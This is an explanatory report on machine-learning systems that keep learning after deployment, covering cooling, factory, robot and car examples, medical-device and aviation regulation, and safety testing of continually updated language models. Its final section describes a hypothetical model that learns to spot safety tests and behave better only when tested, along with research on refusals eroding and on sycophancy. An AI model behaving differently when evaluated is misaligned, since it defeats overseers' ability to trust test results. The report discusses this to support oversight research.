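It is unclear from Google's account whether its cooling system learned while running. In the first nine months, the system's improvement over past efficiency grew from 12% to around 30%, while the number of training examples rose from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao attribute the progress to the additional data, but don't explain how or how often Google updated the model.

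The clearest description comes from a later project with Trane, which supplies building-management systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports on a model that controlled cooling on a university campus and in a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The model learned during operation, but through daily retraining on all the data collected so far instead of continuous updates.

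Faster updates would probably have added little, because the sensors produced only one record every five minutes, or 288 a day. A recommendation engine receives vastly more data than that.

The model was an ensemble, several neural networks that start from different random weights and see the data in a different order. Where they disagree, the forecast is uncertain. Every five minutes, the controller considered 100,000 possible combinations of settings and calculated an average forecast, μ, and a measure of disagreement, σ, for each. It discarded a combination if

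μ + α × σ > limit

where α determines how cautious the controller is. With α at 1 and a limit of 27 °C, a forecast of 26.2 °C passes if σ is 0.5, but not if it is 1.

The controller usually chose the remaining option with the lowest value of μ + α × σ for energy use. Sometimes it explored, favouring options with a low value of μ − α × σ. Suppose α is 1, and one setting is predicted to use 100 kilowatts with a σ of 2, and another 102 kilowatts with a σ of 10. The cautious rule gives 102 and 112, so the controller picks the first setting. The exploratory rule gives 98 and 92, so it favours the second. Trying that setting might save energy and will in any case improve the next day's model.

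This arrangement also makes it less clear what counts as a safety envelope. The controller could guarantee that its settings stayed within fixed ranges, but it relied on the learned model to predict whether temperatures and other readings would stay within theirs, so that check was wrong whenever the model was. The building's management system ran separate safety checks that could change an action before it reached the equipment.

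Luo and colleagues compared their controller with Trane's rules, partly through a switchback test that alternated between them daily. Energy use fell by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. These savings are smaller than those Google reported, but the comparison is stronger because Google measured its improvement against the period before AI control.

Luo and colleagues call their algorithm "similar" to the one in Google's data centres, so Google's system was probably retrained repeatedly too, but they state a daily schedule only for the Trane sites. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the two Trane experiments as evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling. It excludes Google's data centres unless a public primary source shows that they used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control, in which a model forecasts the results of possible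 actions and a separate calculation picks the best.

Google's more famous figure, a 40% cut in cooling energy announced in 2016, came from a system that only recommended settings to operators. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that the claim was criticised because it lacked peer review and others couldn't reproduce it. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues, whose controller learned from stored records and achieved savings of 14% to 21% in a working data centre.

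### Learning on the factory floor

Factories have reason to prefer continual learning because they may be unable to keep years of machine data for retraining. But without the old data, catastrophic forgetting is harder to prevent.

Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026), in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, tested a solution at Bosch, the German engineering company. A network that learns to separate two classes, such as healthy and faulty parts, tends to settle on a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each. Its weights therefore contain information about those examples. Their method uses the weights to reconstruct approximate old data, which makes replay possible without an archive.

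The researchers report large gains on public datasets and on recorded data from a high-volume machining process at Bosch, where the task was predicting when equipment would need maintenance. They also tried the method on streaming data from Bosch machines. Recorded data lets researchers measure forgetting because they know the right answers, but it can't show how a changing model would affect a working factory, where a missed fault may stop the line and a false alarm may lead a technician to replace a healthy part.

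*SuSi-RAG* (2026) describes a maintenance chatbot, already in use at Bosch, that learns in a more modest way. It answers technicians' questions from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts about machines, faults and repairs. In eight months on an active production line, it answered 10,664 questions. Technicians flagged 529 answers, and experts confirmed that 400 were wrong, an error rate of 3.75%. The true rate is probably higher, because unnoticed errors weren't flagged.

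The plant's IT team uses feedback to find where the graph lacks information, then adds the missing records. People are therefore updating the chatbot's memory by hand. The chatbot also leaves the repairs to technicians, so it isn't autonomous.

Some factories go further and let retrained models control machines. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* describes one such system, in production since 2023. In each retraining cycle, the system compares models with different designs and learning methods as possible replacements for the current one. A program called the Conductor schedules retraining across the plant, taking into account which models depend on others.

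*Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes a system that selects a model only if it is accurate and passes an "operator-trust gate", which scores how likely the machines' operators are to accept its decisions. Without this gate, operators rejected 23% of the control policies that had passed the accuracy test. The paper also reports five layers of safeguards and no safety incidents attributed to machine learning.

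The main measure of success was C_pk, which shows how comfortably a process stays within its tolerances:

C_pk = distance from the average to the nearest tolerance limit / (3 × standard deviation)

If a shaft should be 10 millimetres wide, give or take 0.06, and the machine's output averages 10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, C_pk is 1. About 2,700 shafts in a million will then be out of tolerance, if the errors follow a normal distribution. The reported improvements in C_pk were between 28% and 45%, and a 35% improvement would raise it to 1.35 and reduce the number of bad shafts to about 50 in a million. But the comparison was with "uncontrolled baselines", so it is little help in judging how much better the system is than a good conventional controller, or than one that never retrains.

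### Robots that improve through practice

Robots have more to gain from learning in use than most machines do. Developers often train them in simulation, where friction, weight and camera images never quite match the real world, and real joints wear out. Even so, developers normally stop a robot's learning before it goes into use. Behdin and colleagues, who argue for agents that never stop learning, acknowledge that well-known controllers for stratospheric balloons and fusion reactors learned only before they were deployed.

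One of the largest real-world trials took place in Google's offices. In *Deep RL at Scale* (2023), Alexander Herzog, Kanishka Rao and colleagues had 23 mobile robots sort rubbish and recycling over two years, and trained the robots' shared model on 9,527 hours of experience. By the end, the robots sorted about 84% of objects correctly, and the share of waste in the wrong bin fell by 40% to 50% by weight. An office was a suitable place to practise because sorting mistakes do little harm.

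Robots can learn narrower skills much faster when a person is ready to step in. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Jianlan Luo and colleagues trained robot arms on tasks such as assembling parts. An operator took over when an arm got into trouble, and the arm learned from both its own attempts and the corrections. After 1 to 2.5 hours of practice, the arms succeeded almost every time, about twice as often as robots that only imitated demonstrations. The operator intervened often at first and hardly at all by the end.

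That result applies to a prepared workspace and one task at a time. In *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence tried a more general vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The company retrained the model on its robots' attempts to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes, and on corrections from remote operators. On some of the hardest tasks, the robots completed more than twice as much work per hour after retraining and failed about half as often. The company updated the weights between rounds of data collection, so this was scheduled retraining, not live learning.

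Success rates leave out much of the cost. A robot that drops an object out of reach can't try again until somebody picks it up. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) therefore treats practice as a series of purchases. Before each episode, a scheduler chooses whether the robot should attempt a task, move the object to a better starting position or ask a person for help. It looks for the highest value of:

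expected gain in skill − λ × cost

Here λ sets how much the penalty matters. Suppose one attempt should improve the robot's skill by 0.4 points but has a 50% chance of needing human help, while another should add 0.3 points with a 10% chance. If the scheduler ignores the penalty, it chooses the first. With λ at 0.5 and a penalty of 1 for each call for help, the first attempt scores 0.15 and the second 0.25, so the scheduler chooses the second.

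The paper leaves the next step, updating the robot's policy from this practice, to future work. But its accounting shows why robots won't simply follow recommendation engines in learning while they operate. People provide feedback on videos just by watching them, while a robot's failures take up working time, wear out parts and may need somebody to clean up.

Training on the robot itself is also difficult because it competes with the robot's ordinary work for the same processor. Li (2026), in *Towards Deployable On-Device Machine Learning Systems*, found that existing methods largely ignore this competition, which leads to unpredictable delays and frequent failures when memory runs out. These delays are more serious in a robot than in a phone, because a robot moving towards a person has to react immediately.

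### Why cars collect data but drive on frozen models

As far as public accounts show, the weights of the model that drives an automated car don't change on the road. Fleets constantly gather data, which may include a near miss, a takeover by a human driver or an object the car failed to recognise. The developer can use these recordings when it trains the next version centrally. It tests that version in simulation and on test vehicles, then releases it to the fleet.

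Serious accidents are too rare to serve as a quick test of an update. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. If the fleet had no fatal accident at all, the distance for 95% confidence would be:

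−ln(0.05) / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Measuring the fatality rate of a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would take almost four years, assuming the software stays the same throughout. Developers can get answers sooner from simulations and minor collisions, but they could not measure any fleet's fatality rate again after every five-hour update.

The feedback before a collision is also misleading. A car that follows others too closely may complete thousands of trips without a collision and even arrive slightly earlier. If it learned from completed trips and travel time, it would keep following too closely until the car ahead braked hard and it couldn't stop in time.

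A software fault can also affect many cars at once. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) describes how two of the company's robotaxis hit the same pickup truck, a few minutes apart, in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. The truck was being towed at an odd angle, and both cars wrongly predicted how it would move. Nobody was hurt. Waymo began to release a fix on 20 December and had updated the whole fleet by 12 January.

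With live learning, the second car could have learned from the first car's collision. But one collision is ambiguous evidence, and an update made within minutes might have taught every car in the fleet to brake hard for any towed vehicle, including on motorways. Waymo instead had nine days to test a correction before sending it to the whole fleet.

A car also lacks a cooling plant's simple fallback. When a server room reaches its temperature limit, the plant can safely run at full power for as long as the operators need. When a car detects that its software may be unreliable, it still has to find somewhere to stop, using its cameras and perhaps the same models that have just failed. These practical reasons would favour frozen releases even if certification rules allowed constant change.

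### The X-15 crash of 1967

Long before neural networks were practical, engineers tried in-flight adaptation on the X-15, an American rocket plane that flew at the edge of space. In thin air its control surfaces had little effect, so the control system had to move them a long way in response to a small error, a setting called high gain. In dense air the same gain could make the aircraft shake violently.

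The third X-15's flight control system, the MH-96, adjusted its gain during flight, changing how strongly it moved the control surfaces in response to a given input. It raised the gain until the surfaces began to oscillate slightly, then lowered it, to keep the aircraft's response as strong as was safe. The MH-96 was only a precursor to systems that learn while they operate, because it didn't carry these adjustments over to later flights.

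On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance affected the aircraft as Michael Adams climbed towards his peak altitude. The aircraft drifted off its heading and, at about 70 kilometres, entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin at about 36 kilometres, upside down and diving. The MH-96 then began a sustained oscillation, and its gain stayed high when it should have fallen as the air thickened. The pitching grew until the aircraft broke apart, killing Adams.

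The official report, *Investigation of the Crash of the X-15-3 Aircraft on November 15, 1967* (1968), by Donald Bellman and colleagues at NASA, attributed the crash only partly to adaptation. The investigators thought Adams had probably misread an instrument while distracted, and may have had vertigo, which would explain why he let the aircraft turn away from its course. The adaptive system failed to reduce the gain later, after he had come out of the spin and when he might still have recovered.

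The MH-96 had worked on dozens of earlier flights, but none of them had included an inverted dive at hypersonic speed. Zachary Dydek, Anuradha Annaswamy and Eugene Lavretsky re-examined the accident in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010). They pointed out that the MH-96 had no mathematical proof of stability, and a more modern adaptive controller coped better in their simulations. Even a proof would cover only the conditions assumed in it, so an aircraft that left those conditions would still need a fallback that didn't depend on the adaptation.

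## What do safety regulators let a system change after approval?

When a regulator approves a medical device or an aircraft system, the approval normally covers the version it examined. A system that learns in use soon becomes a different version. The regulator can require a new application for every important change, which removes most of the advantage of learning quickly, or it can approve a range of future versions at the start, along with the tests each one must pass.

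The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved ranges of this kind for a few dozen medical devices. The European Union's AI Act will allow them too, but its duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. As far as its public statements show, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has offered no way to approve a system that learns in flight. (Recommendation engines need no approval before they change. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission acts against a platform afterwards.)

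### What goes into a change plan

In the US, a manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again. Congress made an exception in December 2022. A manufacturer can now submit a predetermined change control plan with its application, and once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without applying again.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts that a plan for an AI device should contain. The current version, issued in August 2025 under the same title, keeps all three.

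The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining on new data to reduce false alarms or accepting images from another model of camera. A general promise that the device will improve with use wouldn't qualify. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to make changes, which could be once a year or continuously.

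The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect new data, retrain the system, and test and release each change. The manufacturer must keep test data separate from training data and set the pass marks in advance. If a new version fails because of something in the plan itself, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the old version in place.

Each new version must also be compared with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original can reveal a slow decline over many updates, which is a risk in Cursor's five-hour cycle.

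The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and combined with the others. Changes that look good separately can cause harm together, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

The guidance is nonbinding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. But the FDA says that breaking an authorised plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the agency could respond with a seizure or an injunction.

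Another rule limits drift from one product to the next. Manufacturers can often get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, they must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally authorised. A version changed under the plan can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

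### Automatic updates and updates for one hospital

The FDA calls an update automatic if software implements it without a person deciding to, and treats "continuous learning" as another name for this. It will consider plans that include automatic updates but doesn't promise to approve them. It describes them as more complex, suggests that manufacturers set "guardrails" on the range of possible updates, and recommends discussing such plans with the agency before applying.

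The software can update itself without a person's approval, but each change must still pass the tests in the protocol, so the updates are gated. An ungated system like ByteDance's Monolith could hardly meet these conditions.

Updates can also differ between hospitals or between patients, if the manufacturer explains which local conditions justify the difference. One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that recommends ventilator settings. The original data included too few patients with a particular condition, so the manufacturer retrains the model for them and tailors it to individual sites. The manufacturer checks the new recommendations against patients' outcomes and adverse events, then releases the update only at those sites.

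In a variant of this example, the manufacturer makes the same planned change but has to use a different reference standard (the method used to determine the right answer). The manufacturer must file a new submission, even though the plan included the change.

The guidance also has a long list of questions for manufacturers to consider, including whether they will have a plan for rolling back an update and what they will do about earlier results. A patient whose scan the old version marked clear in March might get a different result from the new version in June.

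### An image reader that adjusts its own threshold

Suppose an AI system gives each chest X-ray a score from 0 to 100 for signs of a collapsed lung, and alerts a radiologist if the score is 50 or more. Its sensitivity is the share of patients with a collapsed lung whom it flags. Its specificity is the share of other patients whom it doesn't flag.

The manufacturer's authorised plan lets the system change the threshold at each hospital, as long as the threshold stays between 40 and 60, sensitivity is at least 90% and specificity is at least 80%.

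One hospital buys a new X-ray machine that produces softer images, and the scores fall. The system looks for a better threshold using scans with confirmed diagnoses, then checks its choice on a separate set. The options perform as follows:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (current) | 87% | 91% | Misses too many cases |
| 45 | 93% | 86% | Within the limits |
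| 40 | 96% | 78% | Too many false alarms |
| 35 | Not tested | Not tested | Outside the permitted range |

A threshold of 45 looks right, but the 93% might be partly luck. If the plan requires 95% confidence that the true sensitivity is above 90%, the system can use this approximate lower bound:

lower bound = p − 1.645 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the measured sensitivity and n is the number of patients in the test who had a collapsed lung. If the system detects 372 of 400 cases, the lower bound is 90.9% and the change passes. Detecting 93 of 100 gives the same measured sensitivity but a lower bound of 88.8%, so the change fails.

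This is a serious obstacle to learning at a single hospital. If one X-ray in 50 shows a collapsed lung, the hospital needs 20,000 scans to find 400 cases, and somebody has to confirm the diagnoses. Meanwhile, the system is missing too many patients at its current threshold, so the plan also needs a response to poor performance, such as telling radiologists to stop relying on the alerts.

A new threshold is at least easy to understand and reverse, because anyone can see the 45 and change it back to 50. Retraining the weights under the same limits would be harder to check. Suppose the 400 patients include 40 children, and the original model detects 93% of cases in both adults and children. A retrained model might detect 95% of cases in adults but only 75% in children, and its overall sensitivity would still be 93%. This is why the FDA also asks manufacturers which high-risk subgroups they will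 test separately.

### Few devices have a plan

Most AI-enabled devices don't have change plans. Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis found that only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025 had one (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The researchers called this a possible "missed opportunity" and concluded that there must be barriers nobody has yet identified. They also found that 72% of the plans reported all three main parts and a way of notifying users.

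The developers of Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, updated its diagnostic model under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, on data from patients who weren't in its training data. The developers also had to check that it was no worse for particular subgroups. They retrained and tested the model before releasing it, and the device did not learn while in use.

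The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026, but there is no public sign that any authorised device learns without a check before the changes take effect. Dabek and colleagues' figures, as Eglovitch reports them, can't confirm this because they don't separate automatic changes from manual ones. However, *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI after approval, describes the devices on the market as generally locked and says that even changes within an authorised plan need controlled validation. *A decade of review in global regulation and research* finds that regulators in China and Japan also prefer locked versions.

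Locking a device doesn't keep it accurate, though. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline, because it isn't a reportable event. Without a plan, the X-ray reader could keep missing cases at the hospital with the new machine, and no one would have to file a report.

### What the EU AI Act says about systems that continue to learn

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and software that ranks job applicants. Before such a system goes on sale, its provider must complete a conformity assessment to establish whether the system meets those requirements.

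Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment if a change made after approval is a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider decided on them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

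The exception works much like an FDA plan, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must define the permitted changes. A provider might argue that "sensitivity will stay above 90%" is enough, while a regulator might expect something as detailed as an FDA protocol. This ambiguity matters most for standalone systems such as recruitment software, because the Act lets most of their providers do the assessment themselves. Higher-risk medical devices must be assessed by an independent organisation called a notified body.

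Article 15(4) covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. Developers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

In a hypothetical clinic, 10% of men and 10% of women have a certain heart condition. An AI system refers 80% of the affected men for a scan, but only 60% of the affected women. If the clinic records everyone without a scan as healthy, its data will show the condition in 8% of men and 6% of women. A model that learns from those records will estimate a lower risk for women and may refer even fewer of them. Video feeds narrow in a similar way, but in the clinic some patients go undiagnosed as a result.

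A test that uses the clinic's own records wouldn't reveal the problem, because the records contain the same bias. The clinic could instead scan a random sample of the patients the system didn't refer. This costs money and means scanning mostly healthy people, but it shows what the system is missing.

### When the European rules will apply

None of these duties is in force yet for high-risk systems. The EU postponed them in July 2026 by adopting an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

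*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) places medical devices in the later group. These devices must also satisfy the EU's existing device law, under which an update may count as a significant change and trigger a new assessment. The cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers to sell devices with static models. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding predetermined change control plans to the device law, but the proposal was still in the legislative process in late August 2026.

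Hospitals that build their own tools already have more freedom. Current rules let them use devices they make without the usual conformity assessment if no equivalent is on the market and other conditions are met. The Commission's proposal would let them share such devices with other hospitals in some circumstances, and keep using them for ten years after a commercial equivalent appears. Freyer and colleagues worry that a company could supply software for use under a hospital's responsibility and so get it to patients without the usual assessment. A tool that learns from one hospital's patients could also take this route, with less outside scrutiny than a commercial device.

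### Aviation and learning in flight

EASA's first guidance on machine learning, from 2021, covered only models that were frozen at approval. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says the evidence it expects includes configuration control, which means tracking exactly which version is in service. It also wants operators to detect declining performance and changes in the data after a system enters service. The paper doesn't mention learning in flight.

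EASA considers a machine-learning model's behaviour inseparable from the data and the learning process behind it, so it wants evidence about both. This suggests that learning during flights would be difficult to approve, because the developer would have to supply evidence about data that didn't exist yet.

In June 2026 EASA published a draft that would extend its guidance to reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the person in charge may be remote or absent. A developer can use reinforcement learning in a simulator and freeze the controller before take-off, so including it in the guidance isn't necessarily a step towards learning in flight.

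EASA's formal rules are still at the proposal stage. Its November 2025 proposal covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

EASA presents the first proposal as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act. That section contains the rule on feedback loops, but the exception for changes fixed in advance is in a different part of the Act, so it may not apply to aviation. EASA's position amounts to a default that models stay frozen in flight. It has announced no exceptions to that default, though it has not explicitly banned learning in flight.

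### How the three regimes compare

| | FDA | EU AI Act | EASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one approval can cover | The original device and the changes in its plan | The original system and the changes fixed in advance | On its 2021 guidance, one frozen version |
| Who examines planned changes | The FDA | The provider for most standalone systems, a notified body for higher-risk medical devices | No announced procedure |
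| Learning without a person's approval | Considered case by case | Possible within the range fixed in advance | No announced route |
| Status | In use since 2023 | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Guidance and proposed rules |

Approval from the FDA or under the AI Act can cover a range of future versions, but the FDA examines the range itself and has done so for several years. The AI Act is more explicit about systems that continue to learn. It may also be more permissive, but nobody will know until regulators start applying it. EASA does not currently approve such a range.

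### Can a plan include improvements nobody foresaw?

Freyer and colleagues welcome change plans but object that they cover only the changes a manufacturer can anticipate when it applies. Makers of innovative devices often can't anticipate them, and a diagnostic model whose learning from new cases is open-ended may improve in ways its developers didn't expect. They also report that in the US, how flexible a plan can be depends on what the regulator will accept. One of them works for Philips, which makes medical devices, but an example in the FDA's guidance supports their point.

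In the example, software in an intensive care unit analyses signals such as blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. Retraining does not reduce them, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission before it can add prediction to the device's approved uses, even though this could be more valuable than the planned improvement.

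The FDA's reason is that the plan included no method for testing predictions. An alarm for present instability is fairly easy to score, because doctors can check the patient's condition when the alarm sounds. But if the new version gives a warning half an hour ahead, a nurse changes the patient's medication and the patient stays stable, the warning may have prevented a crisis or it may have been false. The original test can't distinguish between the two, so the manufacturer would need a different kind of study.

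The FDA expects most changes to a device's approved uses to be too hard to judge in advance. In another of the agency's examples, software that helps primary care providers assess skin lesions can be extended to more smartphones under its plan, provided their cameras meet a set standard. But a version for patients to use at home needs a new submission, because it brings risks the plan doesn't address.

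The objection is weaker when a system learns in order to keep up with changes in the world. A manufacturer can predict that hospitals will buy new X-ray machines, even if it can't predict which ones, and the FDA allows drift in the data to trigger retraining. More thorough testing can also support a broader set of changes. A fixed range mostly excludes new abilities and new uses, which are also the changes that existing tests are least likely to be adequate for.

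*A decade of review in global regulation and research* describes making manufacturers apply again as a lengthy process, poorly suited to timely corrections. The Commission's proposal for medical devices would partly address this with regulatory sandboxes, where manufacturers could test adaptive algorithms under supervision for a limited time. A sandbox could produce evidence about an improvement that no plan had anticipated, but it wouldn't allow the manufacturer to put the improved device on general sale.

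## How can a system be checked when it keeps changing?

Approving a range of future versions only works if somebody can test each version as it arrives, because a safety test result applies only to the version tested. Cursor updates Composer on a five-hour cycle, so a version tested on Monday morning has been replaced by Monday evening.

Testing more often helps, but less than one might expect. In experiments, three rounds of harmless training were enough to make small open models less likely to refuse harmful requests. The best countermeasures preserved most of the effect of safety training but sometimes made models refuse harmless requests too. Very heavy use can expose a rare fault, but this helps only if someone notices the fault before the next update.

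### Three ways for a test to expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses its fictional coding assistant, CodeBot, to describe three hypothetical ways test results could go out of date.

In the first two cases, which are already familiar, CodeBot learns more about exploits and comes to refuse less. In the third, it learns to recognise the formal wording and systematic probing typical of safety tests, and behaves more cautiously when it sees them. It would keep passing the tests, but the results would no longer reflect how it treats ordinary users.

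The weakening of refusals has the most experimental support. Some evidence also suggests that a model could learn to recognise tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, whereas CodeBot would have to pick up the habit from use.

### What harmless training does to refusals

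Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two open chat models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on three harmless tasks in turn: completing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples. The researchers then sent each model 240 plainly harmful requests.

Llama complied with 5.8% of these requests before the training. Afterwards it complied with 33.5%, averaged over the six possible task orders. Mistral's rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7%. Both models did well on the new tasks, so a developer who measured only usefulness would not have noticed the problem.

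The order made a large difference. When Llama learned the science questions first, its rate after that step was 10.4%, but when it learned them last, the rate averaged 47.7%. A developer therefore can't test a type of update once, on a fresh model, and assume it will have the same effect on a model that has already been updated twice.

*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) found a similar decline after training another small model on medicine, law and code. Its safety score, an average of measures of refusal, truthfulness and lack of bias, fell from 91.4 to 43.6. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports that training on instruction data with no malicious content also weakened safety in several categories of harm.

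These experiments used small models and fixed datasets, not live users, and the size of the effect varies. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's test, the figure for Google's Gemma-2-9B rose only from 2.1% to 8.5%. A commercial developer would probably also mix safety examples into its updates.

### Protecting the refusals

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried two ways of doing that, each with the same 500 extra prompts. One trains the model on supplied answers, which refuse the harmful requests and help with the harmless ones. The other trains it to copy the original model, by matching the scores that the original gave to each possible next token. The full training objective is:

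loss = error on the new task + β × error on the supplied answers + α × distance from the original model's scores

Setting α or β to zero switches off one of the methods. The table gives the results after all three tasks, averaged over three of the orders. The harmless requests resembled harmful ones, so they were easy to refuse by mistake.

| Model and training | Harmful requests obeyed | Harmless requests refused |
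|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| Mistral, new tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| Mistral, with supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| Mistral, copying the original | 46.7% | 18.1% |
| Llama, original | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Llama, new tasks only | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Llama, with supplied answers | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Llama, copying the original | 4.9% | 74.9% |

Supplied answers nearly eliminated compliance with harmful requests, but Mistral then refused two-thirds of the harmless ones. Copying kept both models close to their original behavior. This worked well for Llama, which had rarely obeyed harmful requests, but did little to improve Mistral, which had obeyed half of them. Copying is probably the better choice when a regulator has approved the original and wants later versions to behave like it.

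SafeAnchor changes the updates themselves. It first finds the directions in an adapter's weights that most affect safety behaviour, then removes that part of each proposed change. If a change would move one weight by 3 and another by 4, and only the first matters for safety, SafeAnchor lets through just the 4. (In practice it relaxes this rule where safety matters less.)

After each subject, it also sends the model 200 harmful requests. If the refusal rate has fallen more than 5% below the original rate, it runs a short course of repair training. Repair was needed in 3 of 15 checks. The final safety score was 85.2, compared with 43.6 without protection, and the score on the new subjects fell only from 62.7 to 61.4.

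This is the most encouraging result so far, but its safety score doesn't count refusals of harmless requests, which were the main drawback in the other experiment. The main results also cover only three updates, while a system updated every five hours would go through about 34 a week.

### Filtering the data and testing the checkpoint

To guard against a bad update, a developer can filter the training data, test the new checkpoint, release it first to a small share of users, monitor it in general use and, if these steps fail, roll it back.

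Filters catch openly abusive material, such as the messages that Microsoft's chatbot Tay received. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that harmless-looking examples can also weaken safety and are harder to stop because they pass the filter. The code and science questions that weakened Llama's safety, for example, contained nothing a filter would remove.

Tests of the checkpoint can detect this kind of damage, but random variation limits how small a change they can find. Kaplan measured these limits by testing the same model twice, which showed how much the results vary when nothing has changed. He defines the smallest detectable change as one that a test would catch 80% of the time, which is 2.8 times the standard error. With 35 harmful requests, the refusal rate had to fall by 11 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model, to reach that threshold.

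Suppose each five-hour update lowers a model's refusal rate by half a point, and the developer compares every checkpoint with the original using 35 questions, enough to detect a drop of 11 points. The total drop would take 22 updates, or more than four days, to become that large. Detecting a drop of 1.1 points would take 100 times as many questions, or 3,500, because precision improves only with the square root of their number. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, 34 tests a week of an unchanged model would show almost one apparent decline on average.

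Adding questions to a test won't reveal a problem that appears only under settings the test doesn't use. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice, 75% of which was subtly harmful. He asked it whether it would accept more resources or power than its task needed. With reasoning on, its rate of good answers was 1.2 percentage points below that of a copy trained on correct advice, a gap that chance could explain. With reasoning off, the gap was 30.4 points. Companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a model could pass its tests with reasoning on and then serve customers with it off.

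Nobody can write a test for every side effect. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which rewarding a model for a "nerdy" personality made it mention goblins more often.

Repeating a test can also make it less reliable. In a 2026 version of her talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan warned that models may adapt to tests they see repeatedly, especially if the results feed back into training. A gate has a mild version of this problem even without such feedback, because a developer that keeps the checkpoints with the best scores will also keep changes that raise scores without improving the system.

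### Releasing to a small share of users

In a staged release, perhaps 1% of users get the new checkpoint first. If it is faulty, the other 99% never receive it. Where users affect one another, as Lyft's riders do because they draw on the same drivers, the company can use switchback tests instead.

A staged release detects only what the company measures. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update did well in an A/B test because users liked it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI had asked its testers to focus on tone and style but had not explicitly told them to look for sycophancy. A trial of a few hours will also miss any harm that takes weeks to develop.

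Testing each update on a small share of users first also slows down a system that learns quickly. Cursor's Tab needs data from the current checkpoint, and while only 1% of users have that checkpoint, data comes in at 1% of the normal rate. A two-hour trial before each two-hour period of general use would therefore roughly halve the pace of learning.

### How rare a fault can a trial rule out?

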